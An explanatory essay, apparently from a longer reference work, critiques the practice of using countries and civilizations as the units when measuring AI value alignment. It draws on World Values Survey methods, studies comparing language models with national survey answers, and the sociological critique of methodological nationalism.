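# Nations and civilizations as units for AI value alignment: the critique and the alternatives

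## How is an AI matched to the values of a nation or a civilization?

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and stated judgements fit a chosen set of human values. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do much of this after a first round of training on text from the internet. They adjust the model using written principles and people's ratings of its answers. But people disagree about abortion, religion, obedience and many other things, so developers still have to decide whose values to aim at. Many researchers use a country's values as the target. They compare a model with the values of a country such as Jordan or Finland, and count it as better aligned the closer it comes. Some also sort countries into blocs such as "Confucian" or "Protestant Europe", which resemble the civilizations described by the political scientist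 Samuel Huntington, the broadest cultural groupings that people identify with.

No single person sets a language model's opinions. Internet users write the training text, paid raters supply feedback, and designers make choices of their own, while subjective questions have no correct answers to steer the model toward. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that models tuned on human feedback expressed views closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than untuned models did. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. So leaving open whose values a model should reflect does not make it neutral.

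A unit is the kind of entity, such as a nation or a civilization, whose values an AI is compared with or made to match. A unit can be used in three separate ways. It can be a yardstick, when researchers compare a model's answers with those of the unit's people. It can be an instruction, when a user or developer names it in the prompt, the text they give the model (for example, "answer as a person from Egypt"). It can be an authority, when it decides what the model's values should be.

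In applied work, researchers have told models to answer as someone born and living in China, and *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* examined how cultural prompts change a model's assessment of depression (the effect seemed to depend on the model). Companies, rather than nations, mostly decide how models are aligned. According to *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, no established principles govern alignment, and each company follows its own priorities. A few national projects are exceptions, including a Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT that Japan's government began to develop.

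A company in California can measure its model against the survey answers of Jordanians, and can tell the model to answer as a Jordanian, without letting any Jordanian decide anything about it. Most of the research below concerns measuring and instructing models in these ways. This work relies on records of what the people of each country value, and nearly all of those records come from two survey programmes.

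### The surveys

The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and has questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. Its topics include national identity, trust, confidence in institutions, immigration and gender equality. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

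The European Values Study is the sister programme of the World Values Survey. *EVS in a nutshell* (FORS) lists five waves, which covered 16 countries in 1981, 47 in 2008 and 37 in 2017. The questionnaire traditionally covers perceptions of life, environment, work, family, politics and society, religion and morality, and national identity. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork for a new wave started in the first country in December 2025. Under a *Cooperation agreement* (2023), the two organisations collect their European data for 2026 jointly. The two surveys share many questions, so researchers can combine their trend files into the Integrated Values Surveys, which cover 1981 to 2022. Papers on AI usually use this combined data when they refer to "the values of" a country.

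### From ten questions to two numbers

Few AI researchers use the whole questionnaire. They use the Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which reduces each country to a point on a sheet of paper. It rests on ten indicators:

- how happy the respondent is
- whether most people can be trusted
- whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing
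- whether the respondent has signed a petition or might
- how important God is in the respondent's life
- how justifiable homosexuality is
- how justifiable abortion is
- how proud the respondent is of their nationality
- which national goals matter most, out of order, a say in government, low prices and free speech (the post-materialist index)
- which qualities children should learn at home, such as independence or obedience (the autonomy index)

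The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom, which emphasize religion, authority and family norms, to secular-rational values at the top. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, which emphasize tolerance, participation and quality of life. Leuphana University's *New World Values Survey* (2023) announced an edition covering 111 countries and societies. According to the World Values Survey, as populations grow richer, better educated and longer-lived, their descendants tend to move from the lower left to the upper right, which it describes as "an emancipatory moral progression". That description is a judgement that the arithmetic does not use, and a position in the upper right does not make a model better aligned with anyone in the lower left.

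The arithmetic is principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated measurements with a few. In the version that Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published, it starts from individual people. Each answer becomes a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for that question, so that a 1-to-4 scale and a 1-to-10 scale count alike. Each respondent is now a point in a space of ten dimensions. The analysis finds the direction in which these points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the pair of axes so that, as far as possible, each question bears heavily on one axis and lightly on the other. Every respondent ends up with two scores, PC1 and PC2, and two fixed formulas put these on the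 map's customary scale:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent with scores of 0 and 0, the overall average, is placed at (0.38, −0.01). One with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = −1, who leans toward self-expression and tradition, is placed at (2.19, −1.62). To get a country's position, the researchers average its respondents within each survey year, then average the years. The calculation does not use the coloured zones on published maps, and the Institute for Futures Studies warns in *World Values Survey* that these maps are drawn by hand and approximate.

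The two components together account for 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so more than half of what distinguishes one respondent from another is lost before any AI model is involved. The formulas also multiply the horizontal score by 1.81 and the vertical one by 1.61, so a given difference in self-expression adds about 12% more to a distance than the same difference in secularism. This extra weight is a convention of the map, not a finding about which difference matters more to people.

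### Putting a model on the map

Tao and colleagues turned this map into a test for AI. They first placed the countries on it, using 393,536 survey responses from 2005 to 2022. They excluded five of the 112 countries and territories (Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions, which left 107.

They then asked five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, the same ten questions. Each prompt opened with a line such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question, the permitted answers and an instruction not to give reasons. They tried ten wordings of the opening line, replacing "average human being" with terms such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it too soon. They also set the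 models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each prompt would almost always produce the most likely answer.

They then treated the model as one more respondent. They standardised its ten answers with the human means and standard deviations, applied the human weights, rescaled the two scores with the formulas above and averaged over the wordings. The model thus became a point among the countries, and its misalignment with any country was the straight-line distance between the two:

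d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

Finally, they repeated the exercise once for every country, changing the opening line to describe an average human being born in that country and living there. They called this cultural prompting. The more general term is conditioning, which means telling a model whom to answer for. The first round used each country only as a standard for judging the model's answers, while the last also named that country in the prompt.

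In the first round, one of the ten questions asks how proud the respondent is of "your nationality" and another asks about the aims of "this country", although the model has been given neither a nationality nor a country. Its answers to both are still averaged with the rest.

Newer systems have since replaced all five models. When the prompt named no country, every model's answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Cultural prompting brought the answers closer to the survey for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan, for example, fell to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 when it was told to answer as a Finn, and the results were similar for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers happened to be close to Finland's,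 which did not show that it understood Finnish opinion. A good score with no country named therefore does not show that a model can answer accurately when told to answer as someone from that country.

### What the 2026 replications found

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the procedure for five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They shortened the instruction to "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The models again clustered on the self-expression side when the prompt named no country, and again moved toward a country's survey results when the prompt named it. The table gives the average distance from a country's surveyed position in both studies; the last column is calculated from the other two.

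| Model | Study | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Tao and colleagues | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Tao and colleagues | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eren and colleagues | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
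| Llama 4 | Eren and colleagues | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Eren and colleagues | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Eren and colleagues | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Eren and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

Eren and colleagues also made the distance itself the target. A program called DSPy wrote candidate instructions, tried them, and kept those that brought the model closest to the surveys for a set of training countries. On countries held out from the search, its best variant beat the hand-written instruction for four of the five models, and cut Llama 4's distance from 2.01 to 0.82. This is progress by the map's measure, but it also makes the choice of measure matter more, because the search selects whatever instructions shorten the distance. Eren and colleagues themselves caution that a shorter distance need not mean culturally appropriate behaviour in a conversation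 or a document.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four more recent models, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 40 countries. The study asked each model what share of a population would choose each option, rather than asking for one answer per question, and built the two axes as equal-weight averages. Its distances are therefore on a smaller scale and cannot be compared directly with those in the table. With no country named, the models were off by 0.49 to 0.62, which is worse than the average error of 0.40 from placing every country at the centre of the map. With the country named, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24, a cut of roughly 61% to 71%. That is a larger proportional gain than any in the table, though some of it may come from the different way of asking and the different list of countries. The lean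 toward self-expression has shrunk, but three of the four models still placed countries too far in that direction.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the most demanding test of the method. It compared twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers with 88 countries, varying both the wording and the tone of the opening line (neutral, friendly or combative). Every model the researchers could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map, including the Chinese ones. But the positions within that half were unreliable. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries lie from one another, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. The researchers could not place two models because Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion every time, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers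 had trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Some of these questions are among those that separate countries most sharply, so the refusals can't be treated as random gaps in the data.

For each model and question Nguyen and Ahmad also worked out a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompt wordings) ÷ spread between the models' average answers

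Above 1, the noise is larger than the differences among models. That happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. It is a serious finding, but it bears on some claims more than on others. The "signal" in the formula is how much models differ from one another, and models that all lean the same way differ little, which pushes the ratio up even when the whole group sits far from Jordan. A high ratio therefore undermines a statement like "this model is closer to the Netherlands and that one to Finland". It does much less damage to the statement that both are a long way from Jordan. (Nguyen and Ahmad also computed their axes from country averages, where Tao and colleagues used individual respondents, so a unit on one map may not equal a unit on the other.)

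The lean could still be a product of the questionnaire format. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found some support for this suspicion in three small open models. When they asked the survey questions directly, the models clustered in the Western corner, but one model refused to answer 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the prompt, and another answered 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale in 40% of its responses. They then replaced the questions with dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, for instance, they described a company that plans to swap religious holidays for elective ones, and measured the probability the model gave to supporting or opposing the plan. The models' positions changed with the format, but they still leaned toward the secular and self-expressive corner, if anything more strongly. A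 check of the dilemmas with 65 Vietnamese respondents gave mixed support, as people's direct answers predicted their choices in the matching scenarios for six of the ten values.

Given this and the noise figures, the first result of Tao and colleagues still holds as a broad tendency. A single model's coordinates are much less reliable, and a ranking of models by their nearest country is hardly reliable at all.

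### Matching the whole spread of answers

All these studies end with one point per country. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic instead kept the full distribution of answers. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, together with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each option, so they could compare the two distributions for each question without reducing either to an average.

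Their measure of likeness is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To get that distance, one mixes the two distributions half and half, measures how far each departs from the mixture (in the sense of information theory), averages the two departures and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2 it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A model's similarity to a country is the mean over all questions:

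S(model, country) = (1/n) · Σ [1 − JSD(model's answers, country's answers)]

The one model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers became more similar to Russians' on the whole when it was asked how someone from Russia would respond, but not when the questions were simply put in Russian. Even with the first kind of prompt, the full distributions of answers showed that the model understated how divided Russians were on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and favored the side that fewer of them take. About 31% of Russians had chosen "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% "morally acceptable", while the model put 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable".

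Durmus and colleagues present their work as measurement and decline to prescribe whose values a model ought to reflect, so the country serves only as a yardstick. They also concede that pooling everyone in a country is a simplification. Their pooling discards less than the map does, because it preserves disagreement on each question, though it loses the link between questions. The data show, say, how many Turks trust the courts and how many pray daily, but the comparison ignores whether they are the same Turks.

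### A country with almost nobody at its average

A hypothetical comparison of four models with one country shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. In this country, 100 people rate a practice from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Forty-five answer 1, ten answer 5 and forty-five answer 9. The average is (45 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 45 × 9) ÷ 100 = 5.

| What the model answers | Distance from the country's average | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | Chance of agreeing with a person picked at random |
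|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 0.13 | 10% |
| Always 9 | 4 | 0.41 | 45% |
| Always 8 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1, 5 and 9 in the people's own proportions | 0 | 1 | 41.5% |

If alignment is judged by the average, a model that always answers 5 is perfectly aligned with a country whose average answer is 5, even if nine in ten people there reject that answer. The map averages the answers to each of ten questions and then combines the averages, so differences on one question can offset differences on another. A model that is too permissive on one question and too strict on another can land exactly on a country whose people share neither view. Asking a model for a distribution of answers does not by itself remove the problem. Daryani and colleagues did this, but on most questions they reduced each distribution to its mean before placing the model on the map.

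GlobalOpinionQA's measure detects the error and gives the first model 0.13. But it ignores the order of the options, so it counts 8 as no nearer to 9 than 1 is. As the third row shows, a model that always answers 8 scores zero, below the model that answers 5, even though it is one step away from nearly half the population. Some researchers avoid this problem with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Eren and colleagues cite WorldValuesBench, a benchmark built on the World Values Survey, as using this distance.

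The model in the last row reproduces the country's whole spread of opinion, which is the best possible result in any comparison with a country. Yet it agrees with a randomly chosen person from that country only 41.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.10² + 0.45²), slightly less often than the model that always answers 9.

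## What is methodological nationalism, and does AI research commit it?

Every comparison described so far is between a model and a country, including those that keep the country's whole spread of opinion. Social scientists have argued for decades over whether it is sensible to divide people up by country. They use the term methodological nationalism for the assumption that the nation-state is the natural unit of social life and therefore of its study. The criticism is about how scholars work, so even a researcher who dislikes nationalism can make this assumption by sorting people into countries before asking anything else about them.

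The sociologist Herminio Martins used the term "methodological nationalism" in passing in a 1974 essay on time and theory in sociology. The sociologist Andreas Wimmer and the anthropologist Nina Glick Schiller later made it the subject of two articles on migration research. *Methodological nationalism and beyond* (2002) describes scholars who assume that "the nation/state/society" is the natural way for modern people to live together and govern themselves. These scholars had come to treat a nation (a people), a state (a government with a territory), and a society (everyone who lives and deals with one another) as the same thing. *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration* (2003) adds that they take countries as the natural units for comparison and confuse national interests with the purposes of social science.

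### Three ways of committing it

Wimmer and Glick Schiller distinguish three variants of methodological nationalism, which often occur together. They find one, which they call ignoring, mostly in grand theories of modern society. Marx, Durkheim, Weber and Parsons all expected ethnic and national feeling to lose importance as societies modernized, so they gave little thought to why modern societies take a national form. This was true even of Weber and Durkheim, who lived through the run-up to nationalist wars or their aftermath. Such a theorist may write about "society" in general without noticing that they have a particular national society in mind, such as France.

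Naturalization is the variant of methodological nationalism found in ordinary empirical research, where scholars take the borders of the nation-state as the borders of what they study. Economists since Adam Smith have treated the distinction between the domestic economy and foreign trade as basic. Historians have treated the nation as a lasting entity and described how it changed over time. When new states appeared in Eastern Europe in the 1990s, most of their historians did the same.

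Territorial limitation means following a process only as far as the border, even when its causes lie beyond it. A history of English national identity that leaves out English rule in Ireland makes this mistake, and so does an account of French ideas about citizenship that leaves out the French colonies. In *Migration and Methodological Amnesia*, Demir (2022) argues that migration researchers still make it, twenty years after the two articles, because they forget empire. Her example is the Windrush scandal, in which people whose ties to Britain went back through centuries of empire found that their citizenship could be revoked, as though they were recent arrivals.

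### The container model

Naturalization leads to what Wimmer and Glick Schiller call the container model of society, in which one culture, one political system, one economy and one social group all share the borders of one state. Anything that crosses those borders, such as a family with members in two countries, is left out of the analysis.

They argue that the model copies nationalism itself. Early modern Europe had four separate ideas of who "the people" were, and nationalism later fused them into one. Postwar social science then gave each idea a counterpart in its picture of society.

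| What "the people" means | Counterpart in the container model | Why an immigrant looks out of place |
|---|---|---|
| The sovereign | The political system | Seems to owe loyalty to another state |
| Citizens with equal rights before the law | The legal system | Lives under the law without a citizen's rights |
| A group whose members owe one another support | The social system | Comes from outside, yet gains a claim on welfare by working |
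| An ethnic community with a shared culture and destiny | The cultural system | Brings a different culture |

A person can easily fit some of the four ideas but not others. A Turkish worker in Cologne may pay into the German welfare system for thirty years without being allowed to vote, and a Breton speaker may legally be a French citizen but not share a mother tongue with Parisians. The container model treats such people, and migration across borders, as exceptions that need explaining. When a citizen moves from a declining industrial town to a booming city, scholars classify the move as urbanization, but they treat a move of the same distance across a border as a problem and study it in dedicated research institutes. Researchers also paid little attention to the "return" migration of co-nationals, such as the ethnic Germans who moved to Germany after their families had lived elsewhere for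 centuries.

The choice of unit can change what a study finds. Quantitative researchers have usually compared immigrants with national averages for income, number of children, unemployment and welfare use, which makes immigrants look like a problem even when the figures are accurate. They have rarely compared immigrants with citizens who have similar incomes or education. When researchers in the United States and Switzerland did, immigrants often did better than those citizens.

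Many scholars settled on the national average partly for administrative reasons. Government departments produce almost all systematic statistics, and they count the national population and economy because those are what they govern. Most states also tie their universities to national ministries of education, which favour research on national problems. Scholars who want statistics therefore get national ones, and after some years of using them, the nation seems to them the obvious thing to study.

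Scholars have not always worked like this. In 1889, when most European countries had abolished passports and visas, E. G. Ravenstein published the first systematic analysis of migration. He treated moves within and between countries alike, and found that both followed the same laws, with people moving from countryside to town and from poorer regions to richer ones. The container model took hold between the world wars, when states closed their borders and economies became less connected. Chicago School sociologists, who shaped American research on immigrants, collected plenty of evidence that migrants kept up family, religious and political ties abroad, but they assumed that assimilation would soon dissolve these ties.

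This history explains how the habit arose and shows that scholars can do without it, but it doesn't show that the habit is always wrong. A state that runs the schools and controls the borders for a century may well make its inhabitants more alike, which would make the country a reasonable unit for some purposes, wherever the idea came from. How far this has happened is an empirical question that the history of migration research can't answer.

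### How far should the criticism go?

In a 2000 essay on what he called the second age of modernity, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck went further and proposed that sociology replace its national perspective with a cosmopolitan one. Wimmer and Glick Schiller accept that this can help scholars deconstruct nationalism. They do not accept cosmopolitanism as a description of how people now see themselves, or as a political goal, because nationalism still makes sense to many people. Poor and powerless people, including immigrants, still express their demands for justice in national terms.

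Daniel Chernilo, another sociologist, objected in *The Critique of Methodological Nationalism* (2011) that many writers on globalization had confused the conceptual claim that a society and a nation-state are different things with the empirical claim that the nation-state is losing importance. The first can be true even if the second is false, so a scholar who sees states growing stronger has no reason to go back to the container model. Chernilo also defended the founders of sociology against the accusation that they had simply equated society with the nation-state.

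The case against the founders looks weak. By Wimmer and Glick Schiller's own account, the classical theorists expected national feeling to fade, which they would be unlikely to expect if they considered nations natural. The theorists' silence about the nation could mean that they took it for granted, but it could equally mean that they thought it unimportant. Wimmer and Glick Schiller also acknowledge leaving out traditions that don't fit, including Marxist work on capitalism as a world system and the schools that start from individuals. The charge is much easier to prove against routine empirical work, including most research on AI values, where a reader can see that every row in a table is a country.

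Wimmer and Glick Schiller also warn against the opposite error, which they call methodological fluidism. Scholars who commit it see movement and mixture everywhere and treat the migrant's life between countries as the model of the human condition, which is no more accurate than treating the migrant as a marginal exception. Just replacing the nation with a smaller or more mobile group doesn't help either. They say researchers who study "transnational communities" often exaggerate how united these communities are and overlook divisions of class, gender, region and politics within them, and so treat a diaspora as a self-contained unit, as others treat the nation. Demir makes the same criticism of diaspora research.

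They offer no replacement. They think any set of concepts leaves something out, and the task is to find out which simplifications make sense of the world and which leave out too much. The case against AI research therefore has to show more than that a country is a simplification, because every alternative will be one too.

### Where the country enters AI research

Researchers can introduce countries into a study of AI values at four points: when they collect data, write the prompt, score the answers, and choose what to adjust a model toward.

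*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) studies what people in nine countries, among them Italy, Japan, India and Brazil, want to see when a model describes their culture. It draws on a survey that asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important when they thought about "your culture". The question did not mention a country, so a respondent in India could answer as a Tamil, a Catholic or a Mumbaikar. The study nonetheless defines its cultural groups by country, citing the norm in research on language technology and machine learning, which makes it an almost textbook case of naturalization.

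The earlier studies' prompts linked a person to a country in three different ways. Tao and colleagues described a person born and living in the country, Eren and colleagues a citizen of it, and Durmus and colleagues someone from it. These wordings pick out the same people only if birth, residence and citizenship coincide, as they do in the container model. A Jordanian engineer in Berlin is a citizen of Jordan but does not live there. A Syrian-born shopkeeper in Amman lives in Jordan but may not be a citizen. Tao and colleagues' wording excludes both, so it is also a small case of territorial limitation.

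Some researchers also put the country into prompts that produce training material. *CAReDiO* (2025), a method for generating data to align a model with a culture, uses prompts with a slot for the country's name followed by the word "culture". The model that writes the data is instructed to look for points that hold generally across situations, to identify features on which the country differs significantly from other cultures, and to avoid points that many cultures share. Selecting for differences is a sensible way to make a model's French answers distinguishable from its Japanese ones, but it makes the data less likely to include values that French and Japanese people share. A model trained on such data could represent countries as more different than they are.

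Disagreement inside a country usually disappears at the scoring stage. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses 260 questions from the World Values Survey and takes a majority vote among each culture's respondents, which leaves one answer per question. In the previous section's hypothetical country, 45 people in 100 rate a practice 1, ten rate it 5 and 45 rate it 9. If one person moves from 9 to 1, the country's answer is 1, and if two people then move from 1 to 9, the answer is 9. Those two people would hardly change an average, but they move the majority answer from one end of the scale to the other. In both cases, 54 of the 100 gave some other answer.

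Finally, the score can become the target. *CAReDiO* computes alignment from the distance between the model's answers and the culture's answers:

alignment = (1 − distance ÷ largest possible distance) × 100

A model scores 100 only if it gives the culture's recorded answer every time. This is harmless enough as a measurement, but when a developer adjusts a model to improve its score, as Eren and colleagues did with their own distance measure, that treats the national answer as correct and a citizen who disagrees with it as a source of error.

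Of the three variants, naturalization is the one that AI researchers clearly commit, at all four points. They also commit a form of ignoring. Nationalism appears in the data behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, through the question on national pride, but only as a personal trait, one of several that place people on the map. Researchers who use the map don't examine how far states taught people that pride, or whether the same teaching explains some of the other answers. This is a less serious charge than the others, because an engineer who tests a chatbot hasn't promised a theory of the nation.

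### How common is it?

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024. None explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, recorded attributes that stand in for something harder to measure. The reviewers distinguish demographic proxies, such as region, language or religion, from semantic ones, such as food, kinship terms or values. A study of one country's festivals uses both kinds.

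Region served as the proxy for culture in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35, and both together in 17. It is unclear whether the first two counts already include the 17. If they do, 55 papers relied on region or language, and if they don't, 89 did. Most papers therefore grouped people by place or language rather than in other ways. But we cannot tell from these counts how many treated a nation as a culture, because "region" here is broader than "country". One study covered provinces, centred on Jakarta, and its researchers doubted that Indonesia has a general culture to describe. Another grouped more than 50 countries into five large blocs. Adilazuarda and colleagues give caste as an example of a neglected category, and they attribute the gap to the influence of Western debates about diversity on the choice of categories.

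AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, looked more closely at fewer cases. They picked 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by hand, though their results table has 21 rows, and checked them for six faults. One of the faults is using the nation-state as a proxy for culture, and they find it in six:

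- SeaExam, a test on Southeast Asia, which assigns norms by country in phrases such as "In Chinese culture"
- CulturalAtlas, which does the same
- CDEval, which tests models on six cultural dimensions and relies on national groups
- LLM-GLOBE, which adapts a framework of cultural values from research outside AI
- BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 regions and 13 languages
- X-FACTR, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts in 23 languages

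Some of these cases fit the charge of methodological nationalism better than others. X-FACTR tests factual recall, so it has little bearing on whose values a model should match. SeaExam also groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and LLM-GLOBE uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture". Both use units larger than a nation, and separating them by country would have been an improvement. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize BLEnD but also praise it for comparing people within countries as well as between them.

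Six out of 21 is also a smaller share than the strength of the criticism might suggest. Nearly all of the benchmarks have another fault on the list, drawing on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia whose users are mostly Western, urban and male. The count may be too low, because the six do not include NormAd, a test of etiquette in 75 countries. The researchers chose the sample for close reading, so the share is not an estimate for the whole field.

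Wu and colleagues surveyed 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment in 2025 and found that 102 of them (97.1%) focus on majority groups, as reported in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, adds that these benchmarks concentrate on dominant languages and national-level categories. Focusing on majorities is not quite the same fault as methodological nationalism, since a researcher can study the majority of a city or a religion. But the two easily occur together, because once a researcher has chosen the nation as the unit, its majority is the easiest part to sample.

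*CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey found, covers more than 375 papers and tags each by the proxy it used for culture, with language, country and other as the options. It notes that researchers build cultural datasets from such coarse proxies more often than from established social science theories, and that proxies, though useful, can make a culture look fixed and uniform.

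Researchers in the field know of the problem. Zhou and colleagues draw on a theory of culture to criticize the field's reliance on nationality. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of peoples who live on both sides of the borders between southwestern China and its neighbours, applies the term "methodological nationalism" directly to language models. Most researchers who still use countries as units would probably say they do so for convenience rather than on principle.

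### The case for using countries anyway

This defense has some merit. Adilazuarda and colleagues call it "sociologically problematic" to contrast one region with a dominant culture, usually Western or American, because the West has as many different groups and practices as anywhere else. But they also call the approach useful in practice, because these studies aim to show that models represent non-Western practices poorly, and a crude contrast is enough for that. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), a study of language models built for particular regions, similarly calls survey frameworks "useful scaffolds" for early work on alignment, while acknowledging that critics find them reductionist for treating nations as culturally uniform.

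*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) shows what country data can reveal. Luther and Brown gave eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of DeepSeek, a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score national cultures on scales such as individualism. With no culture specified, most of the models came closest to the United States. Told to answer for a particular country, seven of the eight moved closer to it, but they had trouble with Japan and China, even though the company behind DeepSeek is Chinese. It took a comparison between countries to refute the assumption that a Chinese model holds Chinese values, which is the container model applied to software.

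Comparing a model's answers with national averages does not require each country to have a single culture. GPT-4o's default answers, for instance, were far closer to Finland's average than to Jordan's. This is useful to know as long as the two countries' average survey answers differ, however much people within each country disagree. Some Jordanians may think much as the model does, but the result shows that its default is far from the middle of Jordanian opinion, which a developer would not know without checking.

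The defence is limited because a comparison by country can only reveal the neglect of people who have their own country in the table. Kurds live in several states and have none of their own, so a model could misrepresent them badly without any national score getting worse. The same could happen to lower castes in India, whose answers make up only part of the Indian average.

The argument from available data is also weaker than it sounds. The World Values Survey keeps each person's answers along with facts about that person, so researchers can group the answers by traits other than nationality. According to *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a 2024 study by Badr AlKhamissi and others did this without a new survey, taking 30 of the existing questions and grouping the human answers by gender, education, social class and age before comparing them with a model's.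 Researchers who report only a national average have usually chosen to discard this information about individuals. Three of the four researchers on the 2024 study went on to write *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, so part of the criticism comes from people who had worked with survey comparisons.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* rejects the survey method altogether, arguing that questionnaire statistics are the wrong way to test cultural alignment, whatever the scores. This objection is different from the charge of methodological nationalism, and broader. If it is right, it applies equally to surveys of villages or religious communities, so changing the unit would not help.

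### Where people were asked, and who holds the values

Much of the dispute comes from running together two uses of a country. Researchers can sample by country, which means that the country records where they found their respondents. Or they can treat the country as the bearer of values, the entity that holds the values in question. Three sentences about an imaginary survey show the difference:

1. Of the people interviewed in Jordan, 70% gave this answer.
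2. Jordanian culture holds this view.
3. A model that serves Jordanians should give this answer.

A decent sample is enough to support the first sentence. The second requires evidence that the answer belongs to something Jordanians share. A percentage can't provide that evidence, because the same 70% could come from a consensus with some dissenters or from two communities that disagree completely. The third requires a reason why the answer of the 70% should determine what the model tells the other 30%. Wimmer and Glick Schiller's criticism applies to the second sentence, and to the third when someone derives it from the second without further argument, but not to the first.

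Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that researchers can sample by country without treating each country as having values of its own. It contains nearly 200,000 comparisons in which people in five countries said which of a model's answers they preferred. Within each country, the researchers took account of age, gender, ethnicity and similar attributes, so someone can regroup the data to check, for example, whether young people in all five countries want the same things. The majority vote in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* doesn't allow this, because it leaves only a single answer for each culture. Whether the data can be regrouped is therefore a fair practical test of whether a study has used countries only as places to find people.

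The main studies differ on this test. Durmus and colleagues keep the distribution of answers in each country and decline to say whose values a model should have, so they go no further than the first sentence, although their comparison does not divide people within a country. Tao and colleagues start from individual respondents, but they then use one averaged point to describe a model's cultural alignment with a country, which is close to the second sentence. *CAReDiO* goes as far as the third, since it aims to make a model give the answers of "{country} culture".

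*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared models told to speak for a whole culture with subgroups of real people, and found that the models' answers were closer to some subgroups than to others. The favoured subgroups varied between communities and sometimes between models. The closest subgroup is not necessarily typical of its community, and the comparison does not explain why a model's answers are closer to it. If this holds generally, a user who tells a model to represent everyone in a country in practice gets answers that represent some of them, and has no say in which.

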